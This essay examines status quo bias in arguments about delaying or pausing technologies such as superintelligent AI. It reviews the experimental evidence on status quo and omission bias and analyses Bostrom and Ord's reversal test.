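# Status Quo Bias and the Case For and Against Delaying Technology

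## What counts as the status quo when a technology is delayed

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Psychologists and economists documented it in experiments where people stuck with whatever option they already had, and philosophers later used the idea to criticise arguments about new technology. People who argue over a technology often treat one option as the normal course of things and ask only supporters of the other to justify it. An opponent of genetic enhancement may demand proof that it would do good without asking what is so good about the genes people have now. Whether that unequal treatment is a mistake depends partly on which option is the status quo, which is hard to determine when a technology is already on its way.

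One example is a dispute over superintelligence, meaning (roughly) AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence that did what its makers intended could prevent many of those deaths, so lives are lost every year without it. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom answers that nobody should take such a step without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison is weak on consent because a heart patient decides for himself, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everybody.

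The two sides use different *baselines*, the states or courses of events against which people count gains, losses and harms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People can only be deprived of something they would otherwise have, so his baseline is a future in which the cures arrive. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, says that the companies are "gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). Gambling means risking something people already have, so Coxon's baseline is the present, in which we are all alive.

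Neither man defends his starting point, and Haggstrom doesn't quite defend his either. He wants consent for building but not for holding back, though the people who would die waiting haven't agreed to the delay. There may be a good reason for the difference, but it needs to be stated. Bostrom is the most careful of the four on this point because he denies that there is any "risk-free baseline" and describes two risky courses. However, he counts only the interests of people alive today, and he warns in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an all-things-considered judgement would need other factors.

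### Delay, pause, moratorium and ban

A *delay* is an effect in which a technology, or some step towards it, arrives later than it otherwise would have. Pauses, moratoriums and bans are policies. A *pause* is a temporary stop to a specified activity that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. A *moratorium* is a pause that an authority imposes, or that the parties formally agree on, for everyone it covers. A *ban* is a prohibition with no built-in end, although a later government can repeal it.

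*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which the American legislators Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, combines a ban with a pause. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules for reviewing models. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it is a useful example because someone could easily support the ban and oppose the pause, or the reverse.

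Slowing down would delay a technology without pausing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same paragraph asks the industry to slow down. These positions are consistent because he wants training to continue at a rate that lets safety work keep up.

A pause can also fail to delay a technology. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, discusses that year's open letter asking companies to pause for six months. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not have delayed them. Computer chips would also have kept improving during the pause, and developers might have made up any lost ground in one jump afterwards.

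Claims of delay are hard to check because they depend on a schedule that wasn't followed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic said in November 2026 it would begin the first stage of training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the November date. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is decent evidence that a delay occurred, but it does little to establish how long it was.

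A pause meant to be temporary may become permanent. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, listed supposedly temporary moratoria that did, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests and several on genetic engineering. He also cited regulators so strict that the activity they oversaw nearly ceased, as happened with nuclear plant construction for several decades. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) raises a similar worry about funding. Investment drives AI progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", a long slump from which the field might not recover. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds this fear bizarre and compares the people who hold it to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if the technology is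 so valuable, people are not going to forget about it.

Grace's point fits the ban on nuclear tests, since few people missed the tests. It fits nuclear power less well, which was valuable but stalled anyway. So a policy's label doesn't determine how long its effect will last, and when two people disagree about "a pause", one may have a short delay in mind and the other a permanent loss. Conversely, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

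### Three meanings of "status quo"

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, an article on the genetic enhancement of intelligence, noted that "status quo" can mean the present value of something, such as average intelligence, or whatever results if we do not intervene. The two differ if a poison is slowly lowering everyone's intelligence, because preserving the present level then requires an intervention. For a technology under development, the second meaning needs to be divided further, because "we" are not a single agent and include the people building the technology.

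The *current state* is the world as it is now, without the new technology. The *current trajectory* is development continuing at the pace it would have without intervention. A *default* is whatever happens if a given agent does nothing, and different agents have different defaults.

| Meaning of "status quo" | What it is while companies build ever more capable AI | What a pause does to it |
|---|---|---|
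| Current state | Today's AI systems and none more capable | Preserves it |
| Current trajectory | More capable systems keep arriving at the pace companies would have kept anyway | Changes it |
| Default for a company | The company starts no new training run | Preserves it, as far as the company's own conduct goes |
| Default for a government | No new law; the companies do as they please | Changes it, unless the companies would have stopped by themselves |
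| Default for a citizen | Companies and governments do what they would have done without her | Changes it if they would have carried on; preserves it if they were about to pause |

Critics of the AI industry use "status quo" to mean the current trajectory of development as readily as its defenders do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the race between unregulated companies "the current status quo" and thinks it is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. A pause could keep the technology as it is while breaking drastically with that trajectory, so it can accurately be described either way.

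"Preserves" in the first row applies only to the capability of AI systems, which a pause holds roughly where it is. Meanwhile, people keep ageing, chips keep improving, and countries outside the agreement keep building. Bostrom also expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow during a pause. No one can therefore choose to keep the current state as a whole, because every available option, including a pause, involves change.

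Treating the current trajectory as the status quo is also difficult because the rate of progress changes. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company now halved its speed, that would be a large slowdown relative to the trajectory, which includes the acceleration, but a return to normal relative to the previous year's pace. An advocate can therefore make the same proposal sound radical or conservative by choosing which year to use as the baseline.

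The default in the company's row may look odd, because a company with a scheduled training run would hardly describe starting it as a departure from doing nothing. Amodei presented the six-week postponement as a significant concession. It changed the company's plan, although physically it meant not starting something. What a pause would achieve also depends on who pauses. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei's objection about authoritarian states developing the technology first applies to a pause by one company or one country, and asks whether he would want an indefinite pause that covered all relevant parties.

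A law can also reverse the default. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill and the government then did nothing, the regulator would never open and the pause would continue. By contrast, the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have lapsed if the companies had agreed to it and then done nothing more.

### The symmetry assumption

People who accuse an opponent of favouring the default assume that the default shouldn't matter. Under this *symmetry assumption*, a consideration has the same weight regardless of which option is the default and which requires action. The assumption has a stronger and a weaker version, and conflating them causes much confusion.

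Under the *weak form* of the assumption, which concerns only outcomes, an outcome has the same value whatever the default was. Suppose two countries face the same choice between ten years without more capable AI and ten years with it. In one, development is under way and stopping it would take a new law. In the other, a pause is in force and lifting it would take a new law. If the ten years without more capable AI are better in one country, they are better by the same amount in the other. This holds only if the descriptions of the outcomes are complete. They have to include the effort and expense of passing a law, and the losses and disappointment of businesses and patients who planned around the existing rules. Once these are included, an option gains no extra value from having been the default.

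Under the *strong form*, reasons for action also have the same weight. If the first government has strong reason to impose the pause, the second has equally strong reason to leave it in place, even though only the first has to act.

A person can accept the weak form and reject the strong one. Many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die, even though one person dies either way, so it matters a good deal to them which option requires the act. Bostrom and Ord need only the weak form. They judge only consequences, leave open that moral rules may forbid some acts with good consequences, and grant that the difference between acting and allowing might matter even when the results are equal.

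Haggstrom's demand for consent makes most sense as a denial of the strong form. He could agree that a death from disease is exactly as bad as a death caused by AI and still hold that imposing a risk on people requires their permission in a way that failing to cure them does not. He also objects on the basis of outcomes, because Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations. The argument from lives lost to delay needs something close to the strong form to show that governments must not pause. Even if more people would live without a pause, that rules out a pause only if it makes no difference how the deaths come about.

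### Biased judgements and false conclusions

Suppose a critic does show that somebody's opposition to a pause is status quo bias. What follows about the pause? Rather little, by itself.

Someone might start at even odds on whether a pause would do more harm than good, then become 80 percent confident that it would because the idea of a pause strikes her as wrong. If she then learns that it would have struck her as wrong whatever the facts were, simply because she is used to a new model every few months, she should return to even odds. She should not drop to 20 percent, because learning that her reaction was uninformative gives her no reason to think a pause would do more good than harm. Any argument she has that doesn't depend on the reaction, such as one about chips improving during the pause, is as strong as it was before.

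Bostrom and Ord's reversal test asks people who reject a change whether they would welcome the opposite change. They write that failing the test gives "reason to suspect" bias, but that preferring the status quo is sometimes justified. They conclude that the case for enhancing intelligence is much stronger than people commonly realise. They base this conclusion not only on the diagnosis of bias but also on arguments that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one and that the known reasons for keeping it fail.

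Both sides of a debate over delay can accuse each other of bias. Bostrom and Ord made the charge against people who resist new technology, but noted that those people could reply with a charge of bias in favour of the new. In the argument over AI, a supporter of a pause may prefer the current state because it is familiar. An opponent may prefer the current trajectory for the same reason, particularly if they work in the industry and are used to a new model every few months. wolajacy opens with sadness about a revolution that failed to happen, which suggests, but does not establish, that the writer has taken the trajectory as the baseline. To show bias, a critic has to show that the judgement would change if the default changed while everything else stayed the same.

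Agreeing on which option is the status quo often wouldn't settle the disagreement. David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause in the 2023 debate, concluded that the vast majority of the differences between the participants were about predictions, with optimists about controlling AI opposing a pause and pessimists supporting it. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 50 percent, they will probably still disagree whichever option is the default.

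## The evidence for status quo bias and omission bias

A single person can rarely tell whether she would judge a delay differently if it were already in force. Experimenters can test this across groups by giving everyone the same options and randomly varying which one people believe is already in place. If the groups' choices then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from which option was presented as the status quo.

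### Choices on paper

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, ran the first controlled experiments of this kind on 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. The students read short decision problems in class and ticked an answer. In one problem, they had an inheritance from a great-uncle and chose between shares in a moderate-risk or a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, they inherited money. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put a large part of it into one of the four investments, and taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant. Other problems concerned a public budget for road safety, job offers from colleges and the colour of a new car. Each student answered only one version of any problem.

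The figures below are the percentages of students who chose an option when four were available.

| Option | It is the status quo | There is no status quo | Another option is the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| Moderate-risk shares | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| Safety budget: 70% to cars, 30% to highways | 52 | 18 | 16 |
| Safety budget: half to each | 32 | 21 | 24 |
| Red car | 53 | 22 | 15 |

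Each percentage in the first two columns comes from fewer than 50 students, so single rows are unreliable. But across all the versions, 46 of 66 options were most popular when they were the status quo, less popular when no option was, and least popular when another option was. The even split of the safety budget is one of the exceptions.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also fitted a line to the pooled results. If N is the share of people who choose an option when there is no status quo, then:

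- share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N
- share when another option is the status quo = 0.83N

These are the shares you would get if 17 percent of people chose the status quo whatever it was and the other 83 percent ignored the label, though real students may not divide so neatly. If two candidates would split the vote evenly as newcomers, then under the formula the incumbent would win 59 to 41. Unpopular options gain the most because more people would otherwise have chosen something else. An option that 9 percent of people would pick from a neutral list gets about a quarter of the choices when it is the status quo.

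One of the problems is closer to a dispute about the pace of a technology, because the students set a quantity. Acting as water commissioners in a drought, they read how much water the previous commissioner had allocated to a town in an earlier drought, then decided how much it should get. When the earlier figure was 100,000 acre-feet, they gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. The students used the old figure as a guide but adjusted it a good deal, so a difference of 200,000 in the starting point changed the average decision by 47,000, a bit under a quarter as much.

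The groups in the 1988 study were small, and Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, estimated that it had, on average, only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They repeated four of the problems with 311 and then 316 Americans recruited online, and registered their plans before collecting data. The bias appeared again for the safety budget, the investments and the college jobs, but mostly not for the colour of the car, where the original study had found it for every colour.

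Xiao and colleagues suggest that people know which colours they like, and that the status quo in this problem was merely the car a dealer happened to have two days earlier. They couldn't test either suggestion. They conclude that the bias exists but that it would be rash to call it pervasive, which seems right. The safety budget produced the strongest effect of the four and was the only public policy decision among them, but one budget question is weak evidence that effects will be strong in policy generally.

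### Choices people had lived with

In those problems the experimenters supplied the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also had students create their own, by leasing aircraft for a regional airline for two years. Each year came with a forecast of good or bad business conditions, and changing the fleet cost nothing. In the simplest version about four in five students kept their first fleet. A student may prefer a large fleet in any conditions, so this alone doesn't show bias. The test for bias was whether students with the same forecast chose differently because of what they had leased the year before. In the version designed to be cleanest, 87 percent leased a large fleet when good conditions came first, and 66 percent when good conditions followed a bad year. However, only two of the four versions gave a clear effect, and one leaned the other way.

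The same problem arises with real decisions. Only about 3 percent of Harvard's employees switched health plans in a typical year, which could mean that the rest were biased or that they liked their plans. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared existing employees with new ones, who had no plan to keep. Among people aged 42 to 51, 23 percent of the new employees chose the old standard plan, while 43 percent of those who had enrolled before 1980 were still in it. The other age groups showed similar gaps.

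Bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When Harvard introduced a cheaper version of the standard plan that also let patients choose their own doctor, 466 members moved to it in the first year. The long-standing members may well have wanted to keep a doctor who knew them, which is sensible.

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how households value a reliable electricity supply. They asked customers in California to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was the service the household already had. One group of households had a much more reliable supply than the other. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 percent preferred their own service and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service and 5.8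 percent preferred the more reliable one.

These numbers are remarkable because each service was the favourite of one group and almost nobody's choice in the other. Bostrom and Ord reasonably consider emotional attachment an unlikely explanation. But the households had not been assigned their service at random. A family with frequent power cuts may have bought a generator or adapted its routines, and would then have less use for a better supply. The study is good evidence that what people have shapes what they prefer, but weaker evidence that they are making a mistake.

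### Losses, regret and inertia

The best-known explanation of status quo bias is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. If one job pays better and another has a shorter commute, somebody considering a move from the first to the second counts the lower pay as a loss and the saved time as a gain, while somebody considering the opposite move counts the longer commute as a loss and the higher pay as a gain. If losses weigh more, both will stay where they are, even if they have identical tastes. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an economist who owned wine that had risen in value from $10 to $200 a bottle. He occasionally drank some, but would neither sell a bottle at the auction price nor buy another.

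Loss aversion depends on the baseline, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in a 1981 experiment. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain result, while the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the certain result was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When the same result was described as "400 people will die", 22 percent did. The first description uses a baseline in which all 600 die, and the second uses one in which nobody does.

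The two sides in the AI debate measure gains and losses from different baselines, so loss aversion could strengthen either opposition to a pause or support for one.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), covers 146 experiments in which people made moral judgments about the same case described in either positive or negative terms. The average effect was moderate, at *d* = 0.50, meaning that the two groups' average judgments differed by half the typical spread of individual answers. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect.

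Regret is another possible mechanism. People tend to feel worse about a bad outcome they caused by acting than one they let happen, so they can protect themselves from regret by leaving things alone. Inertia may also play a role, since comparing options takes effort, and outside a laboratory people may not notice that they have a choice at all. Loss aversion probably doesn't fully explain the bias. Beenstock, Goldin and Haitovsky, in *Response bias in a conjoint analysis of power outages*, estimated resistance to change separately from loss aversion among Israeli households and found that both were pronounced.

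People can prefer the status quo without making a mistake. Switching can be expensive, for example when a new job requires moving house. People can also become attached to what they have. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar and then offered a swap, and about 90 percent kept what they had been given. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, in which case keeping them was rational. But they don't think this justifies favoring the status quo in ethics, because someone judging a policy should ask what would be good for everyone affected. Other people's attachments count among the policy's consequences, but the judge's own fondness for the present isn't evidence that the present is better.

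The default can also carry information. If an option has survived for years, many people have had a chance to find fault with it. Xiao and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the strong effect in the safety budget problem, where participants may have assumed that officials had already examined the current split. The explanation is weaker for Samuelson and Zeckhauser's problems, which gave no more facts about the status quo than about the alternatives, but a participant who imagined working at a college could still reasonably assume that she knew her colleagues there. Some philosophers go further and argue that a preference for the status quo can itself be rational.

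### Doing nothing when doing nothing brings change

In most of these studies, people could keep the status quo by doing nothing, so we can't tell from the results whether they disliked change or disliked acting. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of car insurance with the same problem. When Pennsylvania drivers could pay less by giving up part of their right to sue, 75 percent kept the full right. In New Jersey, where drivers started with the limited right and could pay more for the full one, only 20 percent bought it. Drivers in both states may have valued what they had, or they may not have wanted to make a change themselves.

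Omission bias is an unjustified preference for harm that comes from not acting over harm that comes from acting. To separate it from status quo bias, you need a case in which things will change unless somebody acts, like the slow poison that lowers everyone's intelligence. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested such cases in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992). People still tended to prefer inaction when it led to change, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from acting. Bostrom and Ord therefore accept that omission bias may explain some findings that psychologists had attributed to status quo bias. Xiao and colleagues cite later evidence that the two biases operate independently.

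Status quo bias and omission bias can push the same person in opposite directions on a technology under development. If companies are releasing more capable AI every few months, a legislator's dislike of change is a reason to vote for a pause, but a dislike of acting is a reason to leave the companies alone. Evidence that people prefer "the status quo" is therefore ambiguous here unless researchers have separated the two biases.

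Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2021), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples from 13 articles on how people judge harm from acting and from not acting. The average difference was 0.45 on a scale much like *d*, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. People judged harmful acts more wrong and blameworthy than harmful omissions, but the effect on what they would decide was smaller. This matters for arguments about delay because someone can blame a company more for causing a death than for failing to prevent one and still choose the policy with fewer deaths.

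The size of the effect is uncertain. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, although the effect survived most of the corrections. Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier summary of the project, gave an estimate of 0.80 from the same number of samples and articles, so the estimate seems to depend a good deal on the statistical model. Even a precise estimate would not establish that the asymmetry is a bias, because if causing harm really is worse than allowing it, many of these participants were judging correctly.

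### Technology older than oneself

Hardly any of this research concerns attitudes to new technology. The closest is *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022), which reports four studies with 2,454 American adults recruited online. It proposes that people treat whatever existed before they can remember as part of the normal world, and judge later inventions as intrusions on it.

In their first study, Smiley and Fisher asked people about aerogel, an ultralight solid made by replacing the liquid in a gel with gas. Few people know when aerogel was invented, so the researchers could vary the date. Half the participants read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and the other half read 15 years after. All of them read that aerogel was now in wide use, then rated its impact on society from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). People who thought aerogel was older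 than they were rated it about a quarter of a point higher (*d* = 0.25).

The other three studies used real technologies. According to *Good old times, innovation edition*, a newsletter article about the research, participants saw when each technology was invented, had a link to its Wikipedia page, and rated its influence on society. Their age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their ratings, and people who could remember a time before it rated it less favorably. The size of this difference also depended on how much a person relied on the status quo in other decisions, which fits the proposed explanation.

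Using real technologies makes the result more relevant but harder to interpret, because researchers can't randomise when people were born, and those who watched a technology arrive may know things about it that others don't. Someone who remembers streets before cars, for example, has seen what cars replaced. The aerogel study avoids this problem but has a smaller one. Its two dates were 30 years apart, so a participant could have rated the older aerogel higher without being biased, because any harmful effects had 30 more years to come to light.

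Participants' ages provide a partial check on this. The dates depended on the participant's year of birth, so older participants read about an older aerogel. If a longer record made people rate the aerogel higher, older participants should have given higher ratings. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, found practically no correlation between age and rating, though older people might differ in other ways that hide the effect of a longer record.

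Wu, a student, repeated the aerogel study with 396 people and did not find the original effect. The average rating was 1.15 for an aerogel older than the participant and 1.04 for a younger one (*d* = 0.10, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.30). Excluding people who already knew of aerogel or misremembered the date made little difference. Wu calls this a failure to replicate, which is a fair description of the test, but the confidence interval includes both zero and the original estimate. If the true effect were 0.25, the chance of missing it with a sample this size would be about 30 percent.

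The two studies were nearly the same size, so a simple average, roughly 0.17, is reasonable. One student project that no journal has reviewed shouldn't overturn a published result, but it does make a small effect more likely than a moderate one. Aerogel is a harmless material that most participants had never heard of, so we don't know how far the result applies to something people fear or depend on.

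In *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, Blanchar and Eidelman (2024) pooled seven of their own samples, totalling 535 people, and found that participants required more justification for changing things than for keeping them as they were. The difference was 0.69, larger than either aerogel estimate. Participants also mainly sought information that scrutinised the alternative. This closely resembles asking only one side of a debate to defend itself, although the samples were small and all came from one research programme.

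### From groups to a particular argument

All of these experiments detect bias by comparing groups. In the election example, 59 voters out of 100 back the incumbent, and about nine of them would have backed the challenger if neither held office, but we can't tell from the totals which nine. Similarly, a finding that people in general favour the status quo is some reason to look harder at an argument for or against a pause, but it can't show that the person making the argument is biased. Asking her whether she is biased probably won't help much, because when Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they themselves would.

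We also can't tell from the experiments which way the bias runs in a dispute over delay, because a technology under development can be both new and the default course. Nearly every adult today remembers life before capable AI, so Smiley and Fisher's result suggests some unearned hostility to it, which would make a pause look better than it is. Blanchar and Eidelman's result suggests a bias in favor of continued development among people who see it as the existing arrangement. Neither study measured both effects in the same people, so nobody knows which is larger.

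## The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test involves asking someone who rejects a change what she thinks of the opposite change. It can be applied to one person's judgements, so it doesn't require comparing groups. Their example is a medically safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence, and they ask only whether the long-run consequences would be good on balance. The opponents they cite fear that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent more destructive weapons, or that an enhanced minority would oppress everyone else.

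The argument against someone who holds such a view runs as follows.

1. She judges that a small rise in average intelligence would make things worse overall.
2. She judges that a small fall would also make things worse overall.
3. If she is right on both counts, the present average is at or very near a *local optimum*, a value from which small changes in either direction make things worse.
4. Intelligence can take a wide range of values, and few of them are near a local optimum. Without some special reason, the present average is unlikely to be one of the few.
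5. She therefore owes an explanation of why the present average is so well placed.
6. If she has no good explanation, there is reason to suspect that status quo bias produced at least one of her judgements.

The argument leaves open which judgement she should give up. She could become consistent by deciding that people ought to be less intelligent, but in practice almost nobody wants that, so the argument mainly counts against her objection to the rise.

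The reversal test is a problem for the view that intelligence is useful only for getting ahead of others. The bioethicist Søren Holm raised the issue of relative advantage when he asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everybody could go there. If intelligence were useful only as an advantage over other people, making everyone less intelligent by the same amount would do no harm. That is hard to believe when the world still needs cures for diseases.

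Bostrom and Ord also describe how the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, came close to applying the test in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The council suggested that a very long life might be worth less, and wondered whether we had already gone too far in lengthening it. It then said that it would not favour shorter lives, and that it did not consider the present average ideal. These three statements are hard to reconcile without an argument about the drawbacks or dangers of change itself, but the council dropped the subject.

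People sometimes confuse the reversal test with a default swap, in which one imagines moving from the proposed future back to the present. Sparrow's *Imposing Genetic Diversity* (2015) describes the reversal test this way, but the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, rightly lists the two separately. The swap compares only the present and the proposed future, whereas the reversal test adds a third state, in which people are less intelligent than they are now.

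### Why local optima are rare

Suppose a parameter runs from 0 to 100 and outcomes are best at 20, 50 and 80. Value falls with the square of the distance from the nearest peak, so near 20 the value at *x* is 100 − (*x* − 20)².

If someone is at 22 on a scale, where the value is 96, moving down to 21 would raise the value to 99 and moving up to 23 would lower it to 91. She would be making a mistake if she rejected both changes, because the move to 21 would help. But she would be right to reject a change of ten units in either direction, even though she isn't at the peak, since the value is 36 at 12 and −44 at 32.

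More generally, take somebody who is *e* units above a peak and consider a fall of *d* units. It takes her to a distance of |*d* − *e*| from the peak, so it makes things worse when (*d* − *e*)² is greater than *e*², which happens when *e* is less than *d*/2. The same holds for a rise if she is below the peak. The positions that beat both alternatives *d* units away therefore fill a band of width *d* around each peak:

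| Size of the change | Width of the band around each peak | Share of the scale that beats both alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 unit | about 3 percent |
| 10 units | 10 units | about 30 percent |

If we knew nothing about how the parameter got its present value, we should be surprised to find that a one-unit change in either direction would make things worse, but not very surprised to find the same of a ten-unit change. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one.

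Small changes are especially informative because, on a smooth curve, a slight rise and a slight fall have nearly equal and opposite effects. If a slight rise does a little harm, a slight fall should do about as much good, except very close to a peak or a trough. The percentages depend on the number of peaks. With a peak every three units, a third of all positions would be better than both their neighbours, and the test would have little force.

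### Four ways to meet the challenge

The 3 percent figure applies to a value that was effectively set at random, but many values weren't. For example, natural selection has had a long time to adjust the human body, and Bostrom and Ord accept that this is a good reason to think the ratio of heart size to body size is about right.

Bostrom and Ord give four reasons why the argument from evolutionary adaptation doesn't carry over to intelligence. Our environment has changed, and reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material matter far more than they did on the savannah. A bigger brain also has fewer disadvantages now, since food is plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can deliver babies whose heads are too large for the birth canal. Some useful traits may never have evolved, particularly ones that do harm when half-developed. Finally, evolution favors traits that help us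 reproduce even if they don't help us live well, and a capacity for cruelty may have been one of them.

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) turn this defence into a question for anyone who proposes an enhancement: if it would be beneficial, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They accept three kinds of answer. The trade-offs may have changed, evolution may have been unable to produce the trait, or we may want something evolution didn't select for.

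Energy use plausibly explains why evolution didn't give us bigger or busier brains. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in newborns, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. (Brain size correlates with cognitive ability at only about 0.4, so size can't fully explain ability.) There is no such explanation yet for why we didn't evolve to need less sleep, because sleep has functions besides saving energy that nobody fully understands. Bostrom and colleagues therefore advise caution about drugs that let people sleep less. This concedes more to people who distrust altering the body than the 2006 article did, and rightly, because an opponent who can name the function that a change would disturb has met the reversal test's challenge.

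A person can also reject changes in both directions without thinking that the present value is best. The metric system is better than American units, but the United States might still be right to keep its own because switching would cost so much. Raising intelligence would require adjustments as well. Schools might need new curricula, and ordinary parents would be bringing up unusually clever children. Bostrom and Ord reply that we would make these adjustments once and benefit permanently. They add that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and that plenty of clever children have less clever parents. They admit that nobody can weigh these effects exactly, so bias can still affect the estimates. They designed their double reversal test partly to deal with that problem.

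Bostrom and Ord give average height as an example of a status quo that survives the test. If everyone became four inches taller, we would have to alter clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. A change that brings a benefit of *b* a year for *T* years is worth a one-off cost *C* only if *bT* is greater than *C*. For height, *b* is about zero, so even a modest cost outweighs the benefit, whereas for intelligence *b* could be very large. They add that the example isn't realistic. People have been growing taller because they eat better, and it would be absurd to stop them just to avoid the cost of these alterations.

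The argument from risk doesn't depend on a local optimum either. Suppose a small rise in intelligence would do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, at even odds. The expected effect is zero, so uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse. If the possible harm were 30 units, the expected effect would be a loss of 10, and refusing would make sense. Bostrom and Ord accept in principle that a larger possible harm can justify refusing, but they doubt that this applies to intelligence. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as clever as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of what we value about being clever. Greater intelligence might also protect us from pandemics and dangers we haven't yet noticed, so even a very cautious person has to count the risks it would remove.

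The *Australopithecus* story is a single case, chosen because it turned out well, and the people judging it benefited from the outcome. It is still a fair answer to anyone who counts unforeseen harms but ignores unforeseen benefits.

The remaining defence relies on a *person-affecting view*, which judges outcomes by their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Someone with this view may see no reason to have cleverer children instead of others, because this would not benefit the children who would otherwise have been born. Bostrom and Ord answer that people alive now would benefit, since a more capable younger generation could take better care of them in old age and cure more diseases.

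The matter is simpler for adults who want to enhance themselves. Nobody would choose to become slightly less intelligent, so either becoming slightly more intelligent would be good for us or our current level happens to be exactly the best one. A radical enhancement is harder to defend because it might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them. But growing up is the status quo for children, which may be part of the comparison's appeal.

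### What the burden amounts to

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test's wording needs modifying and that its burden of proof needs clarifying. He also argues that Bostrom and Ord missed one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Their 2006 article contains grounds for all of these complaints.

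As originally worded, the test requires too much of objectors, who must explain why changes to the parameter cannot improve our position. If the parameter is at 20 on the 0-to-100 scale, somebody can reject every small change and still believe that a jump to 80 would be an improvement because the peak there is higher. Somebody who appeals to transition costs doesn't think the present value is best. It would be better to ask objectors why a small change in each direction would make things worse.

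The burden could be to prove something or only to give a reason. Bostrom and Ord infer only a suspicion of bias when someone fails to meet it, so a reason ought to be enough, but how good it must be depends on how unlikely the claim was to begin with. To raise the chance that the present value is near a peak from 3 percent to even odds, an objector needs evidence about 32 times as likely if the value is near a peak as if it isn't. If the chance starts at 30 percent, evidence a little over twice as likely is enough. An argument that is weak against a small change can therefore be adequate against a large one.

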